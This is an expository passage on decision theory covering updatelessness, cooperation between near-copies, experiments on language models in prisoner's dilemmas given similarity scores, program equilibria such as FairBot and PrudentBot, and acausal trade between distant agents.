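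A defender can reply that the principle assumes what it is supposed to prove, because the dispute is about whether to compare acts after the observation or policies before it. She can add that anyone who would pay the driver has already given up the principle. But this second reply works only against people who think paying is rational. Someone who thinks it is merely useful to be the kind of person who pays can keep the principle and still accept what the story shows about such people.

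Schwarz makes a similar complaint about blackmail, where the victim can no longer avoid the threat. In his example, she could escape ruin by paying $1. He stipulates that she will never face anything like this again, and that the blackmailer is extremely reliable but not infallible, so even a follower of FDT might receive the threat. He says that whether FDT's followers do better depends on what we measure. Among people who actually face the threat, those who pay do far better, but people known to refuse may do better over a lifetime because they face fewer threats.

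Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the conflict with a blackmailer who demands $1,000 and will otherwise cause $1,000,000 of damage. She makes the threat only if she predicts that the victim will pay, but there is a 0.09% chance that she wrongly predicts this of someone who would refuse. A policy of paying costs $1,000, while a policy of refusing costs 0.0009 × $1,000,000, or $900, on average. FDT therefore recommends refusing, even to a victim who has received the threat and knows that the prediction was wrong. That victim loses $999,000 more than if she had paid, because she follows a policy whose expected cost was $100 lower before the prediction was made. If the chance of a mistake were above 0.1%, FDT would recommend paying.

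Such advice may be easier to accept if it isn't treated as a claim about which act is best. *Reframing LessWrong Style Decision Theory as Commitment* suggests that the agent is doing something like "cooperating with your past self". On this view, she keeps a promise that her earlier self would have wanted to make, and CDT or EDT can be right about the act considered alone. Carlsmith likewise suspects that much of the dispute is verbal. Nearly everyone agrees that it is good to be someone who pays the driver, and worth committing oneself to pay if one can. The remaining disagreement is over whether to call the payment itself rational.

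But the agent still has to decide what to do. Carlsmith gives the example of someone who can destroy the world to deter an alien invasion. The aliens invade because they predict that she won't do it. The best policy beforehand may have been to carry out the threat, but doing so now would kill everyone, and she would rather be enslaved by the aliens than die. Changing the name of the theory doesn't make her choice any easier. It seems reasonable to give the earlier standpoint some authority when an agent has benefited from others' trust in her policy, as the hitchhiker has but the person facing the bomb has not.

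### Which earlier standpoint

An updateless agent also needs to know which point in time to judge her policies from. In the story of the driver, we naturally choose the moment before he makes his offer, but Carlsmith asks why we shouldn't go back further. From an earlier point, the best policy might be to refuse the ride, if that would discourage her younger self from taking foolish trips into the desert. If she judged from childhood, she might have to follow a policy that suited a religion she has since abandoned.

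To judge a policy as one would before a coin toss, an agent has to know about the offer but not the outcome, and she may never have been in that position. Carlsmith replaces the coin in counterfactual mugging with a digit of pi. The predictor asks for $1,000 because the digit is odd, and would have considered giving $1,000,000 if it had been even. If the agent learned the digit years before she heard of the predictor, there was never a time when she knew about the offer but not the digit. She would have to imagine a version of herself who didn't know the digit, and decide what else that version knew.

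Here the two changes in the grid become harder to separate. An agent who forgets how a coin landed has ordinary uncertainty about a physical event, but one who forgets a digit of pi must assign a probability to a mathematical falsehood and work out what would follow from it, which is much closer to a logical counterfactual. In the section "Updatelessness Doesn't Factor Out" of his post *CDT=EDT=UDT*, Demski says he overlooked an objection because he had treated the two kinds of reasoning as separate problems.

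Copies who learn different things after the copying are an easier case. Just before the copying, there was one agent with one set of beliefs, and each copy has since learned only ordinary facts about a coin, a role or the other's choice. Both copies can therefore compare policies from the earlier agent's standpoint, and conditional probability is enough to do so. Whether a selfish guard has any reason to do this once she knows that she is the guard depends on what she owes to the agent she used to be.

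## Partners who are similar but not identical

Copies that have learned different things still began as a single program, but most partners an agent could meet never shared a program with it. Even partners that follow the same decision theory or come from the same developer may run programs that differ in many small ways.

A follower of EDT reasons about these partners as she does about exact copies. She needs only the probability that their choices match, and with the standard payoffs she cooperates if it is above 0.5005. She doesn't have to know why the choices match. A follower of FDT who intervenes on the output of her procedure must first settle whether her partner computes the same function. If so, her partner's choice changes along with hers when she supposes a different output. If the functions differ slightly, it isn't obvious that her partner's choice changes at all.

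### Two approximations of one theory

Kollin argues in *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* that two agents following FDT would compute different functions if they had different makers or different computing power. FDT's calculation is far too long for any real agent to carry out exactly, so each would estimate expected utilities by random sampling and use rules of thumb for planning, and the two would take different shortcuts.

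In Kollin's diagram, one node stands for what the ideal theory recommends. An arrow runs from it to each agent's approximation, and from each approximation to that agent's act. The argument is then short:

1. The agent's own procedure is her approximation, so that is the node she sets.
2. Setting it deletes the arrow from the ideal theory, and no arrow runs from her approximation to her partner's.
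3. Her partner's probability of cooperating therefore stays where it was, and defecting comes out $1,000 ahead.

An agent who conditions on her output reaches a different conclusion, because conditioning keeps the arrow from the ideal theory to her output. Suppose each approximation independently gives the ideal answer 95% of the time, and she begins with even odds on what that answer is. If she finds herself cooperating, the ideal answer is probably to cooperate, and her partner will cooperate with probability 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%. If she finds herself defecting, that probability is 9.5%. Cooperating is therefore worth $905,000 and defecting $96,000. If she intervenes on her output instead, the probability that her partner cooperates stays at 50% for both acts, so cooperating is worth $500,000 and defecting $501,000.

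The interventional and conditional versions of FDT give the same answer for exact copies but different answers for slightly inexact ones. Kollin compares the interventional version to a causal decision theorist who believes that a perfect physical copy of her literally is her. This theorist would cooperate with such a copy, but would defect if the walls of its room were a slightly different color. An algorithm leaves out more physical detail than a body does, so FDT's cooperation survives somewhat more physical differences than hers, but Kollin thinks it fails in the same way. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, another paper in defence of FDT, describes an agent who cooperates with someone running "a close approximation of" her algorithm, but Kollin finds no explanation there of why a close approximation is enough.

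A defender of interventions could say that the two agents might be using exactly the same approximation. Kollin answers that there are so many ways to approximate a theory that the probability of this is too small to matter. But with the standard payoffs, the probability doesn't have to be large. Let s be the probability that the partner computes exactly the agent's function, and suppose that otherwise their choices are independent. Cooperating then earns the agent 1,000,000s − 1,000 dollars more than defecting, so it is better whenever s is above one in a thousand. Two instances of one commercial product might easily exceed that threshold, though two programs written by strangers probably wouldn't. The required probability would be higher if the temptation to defect were larger relative to the benefit of cooperating.

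Another reply is that the prisoner's dilemma is easy enough that agents who take shortcuts elsewhere might both do exactly what the ideal theory recommends here. Kollin objects that they would have to agree on which problems to solve exactly, since a decision theory is a table that matches situations to acts, and two tables that differ in a single row are different functions. This requirement seems too strict. Two calculators that round very large numbers differently still both compute 6,288 plus 1,048. If the agent's diagram has a separate variable for each input, only the row for this dilemma has to come from the same mathematical fact in both programs. Kollin adds, more convincingly, that important decisions in the real world are rarely this simple, so agents will seldom be sure that they have found the ideal answer.

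Kollin considers whether the agent could act as if she were running the ideal theory, which does have arrows to both players, and concludes that this would end in mutual defection. Each player would expect the other to imagine a game between two ideal agents and so to cooperate, and would then see a chance to defect against a cooperator.

The conditional version doesn't guarantee cooperation either. Two developers might each give a program a few simple principles and let it improve itself for years. By the time the programs met, their choices might be only weakly correlated, and EDT would then recommend defecting. A program with little computing power might also miss a real correlation. Kollin's claim is limited to agents who are similar enough, and it rests on a judgment that a reasonable theory should recommend cooperation to such agents. Someone who doesn't share that judgment can accept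 the whole argument and still prefer interventions.

### What counts as the same function

Kollin assumes there is a fact about which function each agent computes. MacAskill denies this in his critique of FDT. He imagines a foreign calculator that is just like ours except that it shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. If the sign means the same thing there as here, the foreign calculator works out a sum and then flips its sign, so it runs a different algorithm. If people there use the sign to mark positive numbers, the two calculators run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. MacAskill thinks there is no deeper fact about which description is right, only two physical processes and people's interpretations of what they display.

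This objection mostly doesn't apply to exact copies, because any interpretation that fits one also fits the other. With partners who are only similar, the agent has to decide how much of the difference between them is notation, and FDT's advice depends on what she decides. EDT's advice doesn't, because someone who has watched both calculators for a while can predict one display from the other, including the minus signs, without deciding what either machine is computing.

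A reader of Kollin's post defended FDT by treating a node for a computation as a practical device for predicting what happens when one makes a decision. On this view, agents with different concerns may draw different diagrams of the same two machines, and the history of the software alone does not determine which diagram to draw. This would also answer MacAskill, since a useful model can depend on interpretation without being arbitrary. But the agent then needs a way to tell useful diagrams from useless ones. If she gives two similar programs a common node because their choices usually match, she has used the match probability to draw the diagram, and intervening on that node adds little to what she would have learned from EDT.

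### Noisy copies

Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, draws the diagram in just this way. His prisoner's dilemma pays 7 each for mutual cooperation, 4 each for mutual defection, and 10 and 1 when one player defects against a cooperator. If the partner's decisions are "80% correlated" with the agent's, he keeps one node for both of them and weakens the arrow to the partner. Setting the node to "cooperate" makes the partner cooperate with probability 0.8, and setting it to "defect" makes the partner defect with the same probability:

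- EU(cooperate) = 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 1 = 5.8
- EU(defect) = 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 10 = 5.2

These are also EDT's figures for a match probability of 0.8. With Topper's payoffs the threshold is 0.75, so both theories recommend cooperating.

Whether the picture is right depends on where the mismatch comes from. If the partner runs the agent's own program on a machine that sometimes garbles the output, the two share a function and the noise comes afterwards. If a copying fault changed one in every hundred thousand connections in the copy's brain, the copy has a different program. The two programs agree on most questions and disagree on some, but neither answers any given question at random. The 80% then measures the agent's uncertainty about whether this is a question on which they agree. An evidential theorist can use that number without further explanation, but Topper has to explain why supposing that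 one program gave a different output should change the other's output.

He also simulated a population with three types of agent. Defectors stood in for followers of CDT, Cooperators cooperated with everyone, and the third type followed FDT. Before each game, each player received a signal of the other's type that was correct 90% of the time. The FDT followers calculated that they should cooperate only when the signal identified their partner as another FDT follower. With equal numbers of each type, the FDT followers' expected payoff per game was 6.8, compared with 6.1 for Defectors and 3.1 for Cooperators.

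Topper ran this with 10,000 agents who played 100 rounds in each generation. After each generation, 1% of the population reproduced and 1% died, with high earners more likely to reproduce and low earners more likely to die. Another 0.1% changed type at random. FDT followers came to dominate, and they also did well in six runs with randomly chosen payoffs. When Defectors began with a large majority, FDT followers still eventually came to dominate, but only because mutation kept adding to their numbers. Without mutation, Defectors kept their majority of about nine to one.

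When the signal was correct 60% of the time or less, followers of FDT always defected and spread no faster than Defectors. At about 65%, they eventually took over. This threshold follows from the payoffs. Cooperating after a favorable signal gains 3 if the partner is a follower of FDT who received the same signal and loses 3 otherwise, so it is worthwhile only if the first case is more than 50% likely. Once Cooperators have died out and the other two types are equally common, that probability is about 45% with a 60% signal and 51% with a 65% signal.

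These results don't answer Kollin, because all of Topper's followers of FDT run exactly the same function and are only uncertain about whom they have met. Topper also left followers of EDT out of the simulation because of that theory's "problems and unpopularity". They would have made the same calculation after the same signal, and would presumably have spread just as well. Defenders of CDT can repeat Lewis's reply about riches. A Defector receives less cooperation because of what its signal reveals, which it can't change by the time it plays, and in each game it still earns 3 more than it would have by cooperating.

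### Equilibria for similar players

In Spohn's dependency equilibria, each player's beliefs about the other can vary with her own act. In the standard dilemma, these equilibria include mutual cooperation, mutual defection and some mixtures. In one mixture, each player is equally likely to cooperate or defect, and their choices match 50.05% of the time. Cooperating and defecting then each have an expected payoff of $500,500, so neither player has a reason to prefer one over the other.

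Dependency equilibria are hard to use for prediction because they allow any pattern of dependence that is consistent with the players' choices. They also give two players who know that they are 90% alike no way to include that figure. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) proposes an equilibrium that starts from such a number.

They begin with a game in which all players are in the same position and follow the same strategy s. One player considers switching to another strategy, s′. With probability b her partner makes the same switch, and with probability 1 − b it stays with s. The strategy s is a similarity equilibrium if no switch would pay on those terms:

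u(s, s) ≥ u(s′, bs′ + (1 − b)s)

The first entry in each bracket is the player's own strategy and the second is her partner's. The expression bs′ + (1 − b)s means the partner plays s′ with probability b and s otherwise. The condition defines an ordinary Nash equilibrium when b is 0, because the partner never follows the player's switch to s′. When b is 1, the partner always follows, so the players must adopt whichever shared strategy is best for them, as exact copies would under EDT.

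In the standard dilemma, suppose both players are set to defect, which gives each $1,000. If one switches to cooperating, she gets $1,000,000 with probability b and nothing otherwise. The switch pays if 1,000,000b is more than 1,000, so mutual defection stops being an equilibrium once b passes 0.001. If both players are instead set to cooperate, switching to defection also stops paying once b passes 0.001.

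A threshold of 0.001 looks far more favorable to cooperation than EDT's 0.5005. The two numbers measure different things, though. A partner who doesn't follow the agent's switch stays put, so b, like g in the discussion of the tickle defence, measures how much her act changes the partner's probability of cooperating. A coin that ignores her has a b of 0, yet it matches her half the time. If she stays at the original strategy, her partner matches her for certain, and if she switches, it matches her with probability b. The average of those two match probabilities is (1 + b)/2, which is 0.5005 when b is 0.001. This is the average that Lewis used. The same conversion holds for other dilemmas in which defecting gains the same amount whatever the partner does:

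| Payoffs (T, R, P, S) | Threshold for b | Threshold for q |
|---|---|---|
| **1,001,000; 1,000,000; 1,000; 0** | 0.001 | 0.5005 |
| **3, 2, 1, 0** | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| **6, 5, 1, 0** | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| **11, 10, 1, 0** | 0.1 | 0.55 |

So the threshold isn't new, but the definition allows a gradual change from strangers to exact copies, which an all-or-nothing test of whether two functions are the same can't provide. Kundu and colleagues prove that in any two-player game of this symmetrical kind, an equilibrium gives each player at least the best payoff from a shared strategy, minus (1 − b) times the difference between her highest and lowest possible payoffs. Nearly exact copies therefore do nearly as well as exact ones whenever an equilibrium exists. But some games with three acts have no equilibrium for any b strictly between 0 and 1.

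The definition doesn't specify how an agent would arrive at b. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that could learn something like it. In standard theories, a learning agent predicts the world and treats its own behavior as separate from it. An "embedded" agent predicts both at once, using hypotheses about whole universes that contain it. If such an agent gives weight to universes in which similar programs behave similarly, its own act becomes evidence about its partner's, and it cooperates with an exact copy for the same reasons an EDT agent would.

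An idealized learner that assigns higher prior probability to universes with shorter descriptions will favor a universe with two similar agents over one with two unrelated agents, because the shared part only needs to be described once. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues prove that such a learner always starts with some expectation that its behavior and its surroundings are correlated. They don't prove that this correlation is large, however, and even with the standard payoffs, it must pass a threshold before the learner cooperates.

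They also prove that these agents approach an equilibrium in which each does what is best according to its own beliefs, as long as the true universe is among their hypotheses. They credit Spohn's dependency equilibria as one inspiration. Their equilibrium may share a weakness with Spohn's, since an agent that never cooperates can stay wrong about what its partner would do if the agent cooperated.

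### Language models told how similar they are

Large language models are a natural example of inexact copies. Thousands of agents may run on one underlying model with different instructions, and models from different companies have learned from much of the same text. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that if nobody mentions similarity, recent models consistently defect in single-shot dilemmas, as CDT recommends, whether or not they reason at length before answering.

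Kundu and colleagues added a similarity score. They told each of nine models to maximize its own points in a dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and said that the other agent's decision-making was X% similar to its own. The models interpreted the first wording, "you are X% similar to your opponent", in several incompatible ways, including as a likeness in values or style and as the chance that the two answers were correlated. In the final wording, they explained that the score described how similarly the two agents reason and reach conclusions about the same strategic problem, and that the other agent could also see it. The researchers varied the score from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points and took ten samples for each decision.

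Without a score, eight of the nine models defected essentially every time. With one, six of them moved from always defecting at 0% to always cooperating at 100%: Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B. They reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. The other three behaved differently:

- GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score.
- Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80%, in seven samples out of ten, and then less as the score rose, until it was always defecting.
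- GPT-4o, the oldest of the nine, mixed the two acts at every score and cooperated only slightly more as the score went up.

The written reasoning suggests that most of this cooperation was selfish. Superrational arguments like Hofstadter's became more common as the score rose, appearing in up to 96% of answers, while very few answers expressed a wish to maximize the players' total. Claude Haiku's reasoning contained both sides of the old dispute. At 80%, one answer valued cooperating at 1.6 and defecting at 1.4, which is EDT's calculation with a match probability of 0.8. At 100%, another answer started from the dominance of defecting and inferred that an identical reasoner would see this and defect too. That answer used the match to predict the partner's choice only after settling on defecting, and left out what the match implied about cooperating.

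The models may have treated the score as a match probability or as the chance that the partner follows a switch. With the original payoffs, the first reading gives a threshold of 75% and the second 50%, and the models' shift to full cooperation between 60% and 80% doesn't clearly favor either. Kundu and colleagues therefore raised the reward for cooperating, using the payoffs in the last two rows of the table. Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma then cooperated almost always once the score reached a level between 10% and 30%. These levels are far below the match-probability thresholds of 60% and 55%, and close to the 20% and 10% that the similarity equilibrium predicts. When Gemini reasoned at the highest setting, its shift to cooperation in the original game also became very sharp, as the theory predicts.

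The written answers show how this happens. In a typical one, the model assumes that its partner will copy its act with a probability equal to the score, and will otherwise defect, as an independent player would. Cooperating and defecting are then worth the same at a score of exactly 50%. At that score, Kimi cooperated in one answer because it thought similar reasoning made mutual cooperation possible, and defected in another because it thought defecting was safer if the score was slightly wrong.

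Some of the results do not fit an agent that weighs evidence. When the prompt gave the percentage by which the players were "different" or "dissimilar" instead of their similarity, which carries the same information, Gemma cooperated only at a difference of 0% and Claude Haiku always defected. Gemini, Grok and Qwen cooperated to some extent when told only that a score existed but was unavailable. In a public goods game with two other players, only Gemini still cooperated at high rates when the similarity score was high, although the threshold for that game is also 50%.

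The clearest failure came with scores that meant nothing. In two conditions, the prompt said that the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls that an outside process had assigned to each agent. Such a score is no evidence about anyone's strategy, so an agent following EDT should ignore it and defect. Gemini and Claude Haiku cooperated anyway as the score rose. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly recognized the scores as noise, but even they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time when the score reached 100%. (People do something similar. Kundu and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were more helpful to strangers who shared their birthday.)

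Scores based on real behavior can mislead too. Kundu and colleagues measured how often five of the models gave the same answers on personality questions, moral dilemmas, decision problems and a very hard academic exam. They also had the models read each other's answers and reasoning and judge how similar they were. The exam answers differed a great deal, but the other scores ranged from 62% to 99%. One of the five was GPT 5.4 mini, which defects whatever the score. A model that agrees with it about moral dilemmas and cooperates for that reason will get nothing, because their agreement doesn't extend to the prisoner's dilemma.

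On the exam, when similarity scores were calculated from the rate of identical answers, the models defected almost every time and averaged 1.02 points, barely more than they would get from mutual defection. The models' own judgments gave much higher scores, and with those the same models averaged 1.62 points. But the judgments were worse evidence of similarity, because they depended more on which model was judging than on which model it judged.

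Being told that a partner is the same model might affect cooperation even apart from any correlation between their choices. Za, Panos and Čuhel tested the two effects separately in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* (2026), a study of seven models and more than 200,000 decisions. The models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices were correlated with their own as with a correlated copy. EDT predicts this, since under EDT the partner's identity matters only as evidence. The result counts against FDT only if the correlated stranger clearly computes a different function, and a model that expects a stranger to reach the same conclusion as it does may well be assuming that they both use the same reasoning.

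Models can also judge their partner without a score. Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) report in *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation* that agents built on foundation models consistently settle into stable cooperation in simple social dilemmas if they plan optimally. They explain this with the theory of embedded agents, in which an agent infers from its partner's behavior that the two are similar, and then treats its own leaning towards cooperation as evidence that its partner leans the same way. According to Kundu and colleagues, these agents could see records of earlier play when they chose. Tewolde's models had no such records, which may be why they defected.

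### Capability and evidential answers

Researchers have also asked models directly which theory they favor. Epoch AI describes a benchmark, DTBench, whose questions are mostly by the decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld. It has 407 questions with objectively correct answers, which test whether a model can reason about problems like Newcomb's. Another 130 are about the model's own attitudes, such as whether it recommends taking one box. Oesterheld and colleagues found in 2025 that more capable models tended to give answers more favorable to EDT. Kundu and colleagues quote Anthropic as finding the same trend in its 2026 evaluations of Claude Opus 4.7.

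Models that reason better tend to favor EDT, and most human decision theorists reject it, but neither majority shows which view is right. Models learn from human writing, including a large amount of online discussion that favors one-boxing, so their agreement with that discussion is not an independent check. A causal decision theorist can accept every result in these experiments, including the higher scores of cooperating pairs, and still hold that each model would have earned one more point by defecting. Kundu and colleagues offer their equilibrium as a description of how models behave, and doubt that they can settle whether an ideally rational agent would behave that way.

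The experiments bear more directly on the premises of the argument for cooperating. An evidential theorist needs to know how likely the partner is to choose the same way she does, and with language models this can be measured by running the game many times. The results can also show that an agent is reasoning badly by its own standards. If a model says it cooperates because the choices are correlated, but also cooperates when a coin toss decides its partner's choice, followers of CDT, EDT and FDT can all recognize the mistake.

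Attitude questions are harder to interpret. Emery Cooper gives an example in which a programmer, Alice, asks her AI assistant whether a learning program will behave as she wants. The assistant notices that the program will produce an agent closer to CDT than to EDT, and the question is whether it must warn her. Claude Opus 4.7 answered "no" all four times, which the scoring counts as favoring CDT. But a committed evidential theorist could also answer "no" because she thinks assistants have no duty to raise the matter.

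A model's answers to several problems are more informative about its decision theory than a single score. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* reports that leading models from early 2026 took one box in Newcomb's problem but chose to smoke in the smoking lesion problem. That combination rules out CDT and the simplest form of EDT. It fits both FDT and an evidential theorist who knows her own desires equally well, so it doesn't distinguish FDT from EDT, whereas Kollin's near-copies would.

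Training can also change these attitudes. In *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, researchers gave Kimi K2.6 further reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earns reward, in dilemmas against a twin. Afterwards, in 1,000 samples, the model was 3.4 times as likely to call CDT the correct theory, and the shift extended to abstract questions. Before this training, Kimi was one of the six models in Kundu and colleagues' experiment that always cooperated with a partner described as 100% similar.

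## Acausal trade between agents who are not copies

Two copies in the twin dilemma have the same two options, so each only has to ask whether the other will choose as she does. When the partner has different goals and a different design, matching acts may be useless. For example, one agent might want more staples in the universe, while another, far away, wants more green objects. If both make gray staples, only the first gains, and if both paint rocks green, only the second does. Stuart Armstrong, who uses these two goals to illustrate an ideal trade, has both agents make green staples. To do that, each must infer what the other wants and judge whether it would return the favor.

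Acausal trade is an exchange of benefits between agents who cannot affect each other, in which each acts on what it expects the other to do. Each may lack direct evidence that the other exists.

In *"Fully" acausal trade*, Armstrong (2019) distinguishes a copy in the next room from a copy in another universe. Players in neighboring rooms can interact after they choose, and in the usual story they do, because each sends the other a million dollars. Nothing can pass between separate universes, so an agent can gain from trade between them only if she cares about what happens in places she will never see, as the agent who likes staples does.

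### A trade in numbers

Suppose two distant agents can each give up 1 unit of what they value to produce 3 units of what the other values. If both give, each gains 2, and if neither gives, each gains 0. If only one gives, the giver loses 1 and the other gains 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and an agent who follows CDT gives nothing.

Under EDT, the two acts are worth:

- EU(give) = 3 × P(other gives | she gives) − 1
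- EU(keep) = 3 × P(other gives | she keeps)

Let g again be the difference that her act makes to her confidence that the other player will give, which here is the first of these probabilities minus the second. EDT recommends giving when 3g is more than 1, so g must be above 1/3. If the match probability q is the same for both acts, g equals 2q − 1, and EDT recommends giving when q is above 2/3. When q is 0.8, giving is worth 1.4 and keeping is worth 0.6. When q is 0.6, giving is worth 0.8 and keeping is worth 1.2.

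This assumes that the other agent exists and knows what she wants. Let e be her probability that it exists, and w her probability that it would guess her wants correctly. If neither depends on her act, she should give only if:

3 × e × w × g > 1

If e, w and g are all 0.7, their product is 0.343, which is just enough. If they are all 0.6, the product is 0.216 and she should keep her unit. If w is below 1/3, no correlation is strong enough, because a willing partner would too often produce the wrong thing.

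Whether to cooperate also depends on the partner's decision theory. *Anthropic decision theory* (2011) points out that cooperating with a causal decision theorist, who would not cooperate in return, would be foolish, but that two evidential decision makers could cooperate if they thought they would probably reach the same decision.

Between copies, g is high because both run the same program. Agents with different designs need some other link. They might reason alike about this one problem, or each might understand the other well enough to base its own choice on what the other will do.

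### Programs that read each other's code

The clearest model of agents who respond to each other in this way is the program game, which gives them far more information than distant agents would have. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) defines it as a game in which each player chooses a program that receives the other player's program as input and outputs "cooperate" or "defect".

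R. Preston McAfee in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988 each described a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Moshe Tennenholtz reproduced the result in 2004 and introduced the subject's main concept, program equilibrium, which is a pair of programs such that neither player could do better by submitting a different one. With the standard payoffs, two of these programs earn $1,000,000 each. If one player submits any other program, the opponent's program defects and that player gets at most $1,000.

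*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls this program CliqueBot, because it cooperates only with a clique of agents identical to itself. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) notes that adding a comment to one program's code makes the other defect, even though the comment doesn't change how the program runs. A programmer could add a list of acceptable partners, but then the programmer, not the program, would be reasoning about whom to trust.

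A program could instead simulate its opponent and copy what it does. Two such programs would never finish, since each would simulate the other simulating it. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes a program that avoids this by cooperating outright with a small probability ε and running the simulation the rest of the time. Eventually one of the nested simulations cooperates outright, so the program simulating it cooperates too, and so on back up to the players. If ε is 5%, this takes 20 levels on average. The drawback is that the program also cooperates with a defector 5% of the time. With three players, each program has two others to simulate, so for any ε below one half the number of simulations tends to keep growing.

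Barasz and colleagues describe a program called FairBot, which searches for a proof, in ordinary arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds one and defects if it doesn't. As long as arithmetic proves only truths, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so no opponent can exploit it.

It is less obvious what two FairBots do to each other. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so it looks as though both could wait forever for the other to go first. Löb's theorem, which led the program in Troll Bridge to stay off the bridge, here leads both programs to cooperate. Call the two programs One and Two, and suppose that different people wrote them:

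1. If there is a proof that One cooperates, Two will find it and cooperate. If there is a proof that Two cooperates, One will find it and cooperate.
2. A proof that both cooperate would contain a proof about each.
3. So if there is a proof that both cooperate, then both do cooperate.
4. Anyone can establish step 3 by examining the two programs, so arithmetic can prove it.
5. By Löb's theorem, arithmetic can therefore prove outright that both cooperate.
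6. Each program finds the proof and cooperates.

Vladimir Slepnev first proved this result. It depends on FairBot cooperating only if it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate. By the same reasoning, two programs that cooperate unless they find a proof that the other will defect would both defect.

The argument depends only on the rule the programs follow, not on their source code, so two FairBots can cooperate even if their programmers used different languages or, within limits, different systems of logic. They also do not need unlimited time, because a version of Löb's theorem holds for proofs of limited length, provided the limit is high enough.

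FairBot's one defect is that it also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone. Barasz and colleagues illustrate the problem with a person who has a cold and is deciding whether to go out and infect her friends. The virus could mutate and put her in hospital, but almost certainly won't. The payoffs can be set out as a prisoner's dilemma in which the virus always cooperates, yet nobody thinks she should go out for the virus's benefit.

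Their second program, PrudentBot, cooperates only if it can prove both that its opponent will cooperate with it and that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. For the second proof, it uses a stronger system, arithmetic plus the assumption that arithmetic is consistent. It needs this assumption to cooperate with FairBot, which defects against a constant defector only because it finds no proof that the defector will cooperate. If arithmetic were inconsistent, such a proof would exist, because an inconsistent system can prove anything.

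| | Identical program | Same rule, different text | Always cooperates | Always defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CliqueBot** | Cooperate | Defect | Defect | Defect |
| **FairBot** | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate | Defect |
| **PrudentBot** | Cooperate | Cooperate | Defect | Defect |

FairBot and PrudentBot also cooperate with each other. But no program, including PrudentBot, could be the best against every opponent, because for any program X, someone could write an opponent that cooperates with every program except X.

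### What the code was doing

These programs cooperate without any new decision theory. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) defines a program equilibrium as a Nash equilibrium of a larger game in which the moves are programs. A follower of CDT who expects to face CliqueBot or FairBot has an ordinary causal reason to submit the same program, because her opponent's program will read hers and respond to it. She is in the same position as the agent who could bind herself on Monday, before anyone copied her. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, so she still needs some reason to expect a conditional cooperator.

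Duclaux and colleagues then weaken the assumption that each program sees the other's code. Each program instead receives probabilities for which program it might be facing. These depend on the program the other player actually submitted, but may not identify it. If they always identify it, the result is the original program game. If they are the same whatever the other player submitted, the players are effectively back in the plain dilemma, where defecting dominates. In their experiments, greater transparency increased both the amount of cooperation that equilibria could sustain and the amount that emerged when more successful programs spread through a population.

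Distant agents who have never observed each other are at the opaque end of this range. A distant agent's beliefs about me come from its general ideas about what sorts of agent exist, and would be the same if I ran a different program. My choice of program therefore has no effect on what it does, so I no longer have a causal reason to be a conditional cooperator. FairBot also loses its guarantee, because a proof about a guessed program doesn't protect it if the guess is wrong.

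If distant agents tend to guess right about agents like me, my decision is still evidence about what they have predicted, as in Newcomb's problem. Barasz and colleagues note the likeness to that problem but stress that their own setting is artificial, since it assumes a perfectly reliable exchange of code and may require enormous computations. They answer "no, not yet" to the question of whether their results show that intelligent agents would cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma.

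### Cooperation across a large universe

Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, extends superrational cooperation between similar players to civilizations that cannot contact each other or read each other's code. He draws on physics to claim that the universe is probably very large or one of many. There may then be civilizations beyond our reach, some of which reason about such problems much as we do but have other values. If we take their values into account when we act, that is evidence that they also take ours into account. This idea is now called evidential cooperation in large worlds.

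In *Invitation to comment on a draft*, Oesterheld explains that X may have reason to help Y even if X is certain that Y can never benefit X. By helping, X gets evidence that other agents, who are in the same position towards X as X is towards Y, will help X. For example, Ann might be able to help only Bea, Bea only Cleo, and Cleo only Ann. With the earlier numbers, Ann should give if doing so raises her probability that Cleo gives by more than 1/3, whatever Bea does. As in the twin dilemma, no player has to check that the others have cooperated.

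Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, turned the idea into a formal model. In one of his examples there are two types of agent with different values, and both types are equally common. An agent can produce 3 units for her own type's values and nothing for the other's, or she can compromise and produce 2 for each. She cares about her values wherever anyone promotes them. Suppose that all the agents choose alike:

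| | She expects if all compromise | She expects if all are selfish |
|---|---|---|
| **One other agent** | 2 + 2 = 4 | 3 + 1.5 = 4.5 |
| **Ten other agents** | 2 + 20 = 22 | 3 + 15 = 18 |

A selfish agent elsewhere is worth 1.5 to her on average, because half of such agents share her values and produce 3. With one other agent, she would give up more by compromising than she could expect to gain. With ten, her own sacrifice is relatively small, and the choice depends mainly on how many of the others have different values. In a very large population, compromise gives her 2 per agent and selfishness gives her 3 multiplied by the fraction who share her values, so she should compromise only if more than a third of them disagree with her.

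### Choosing the terms

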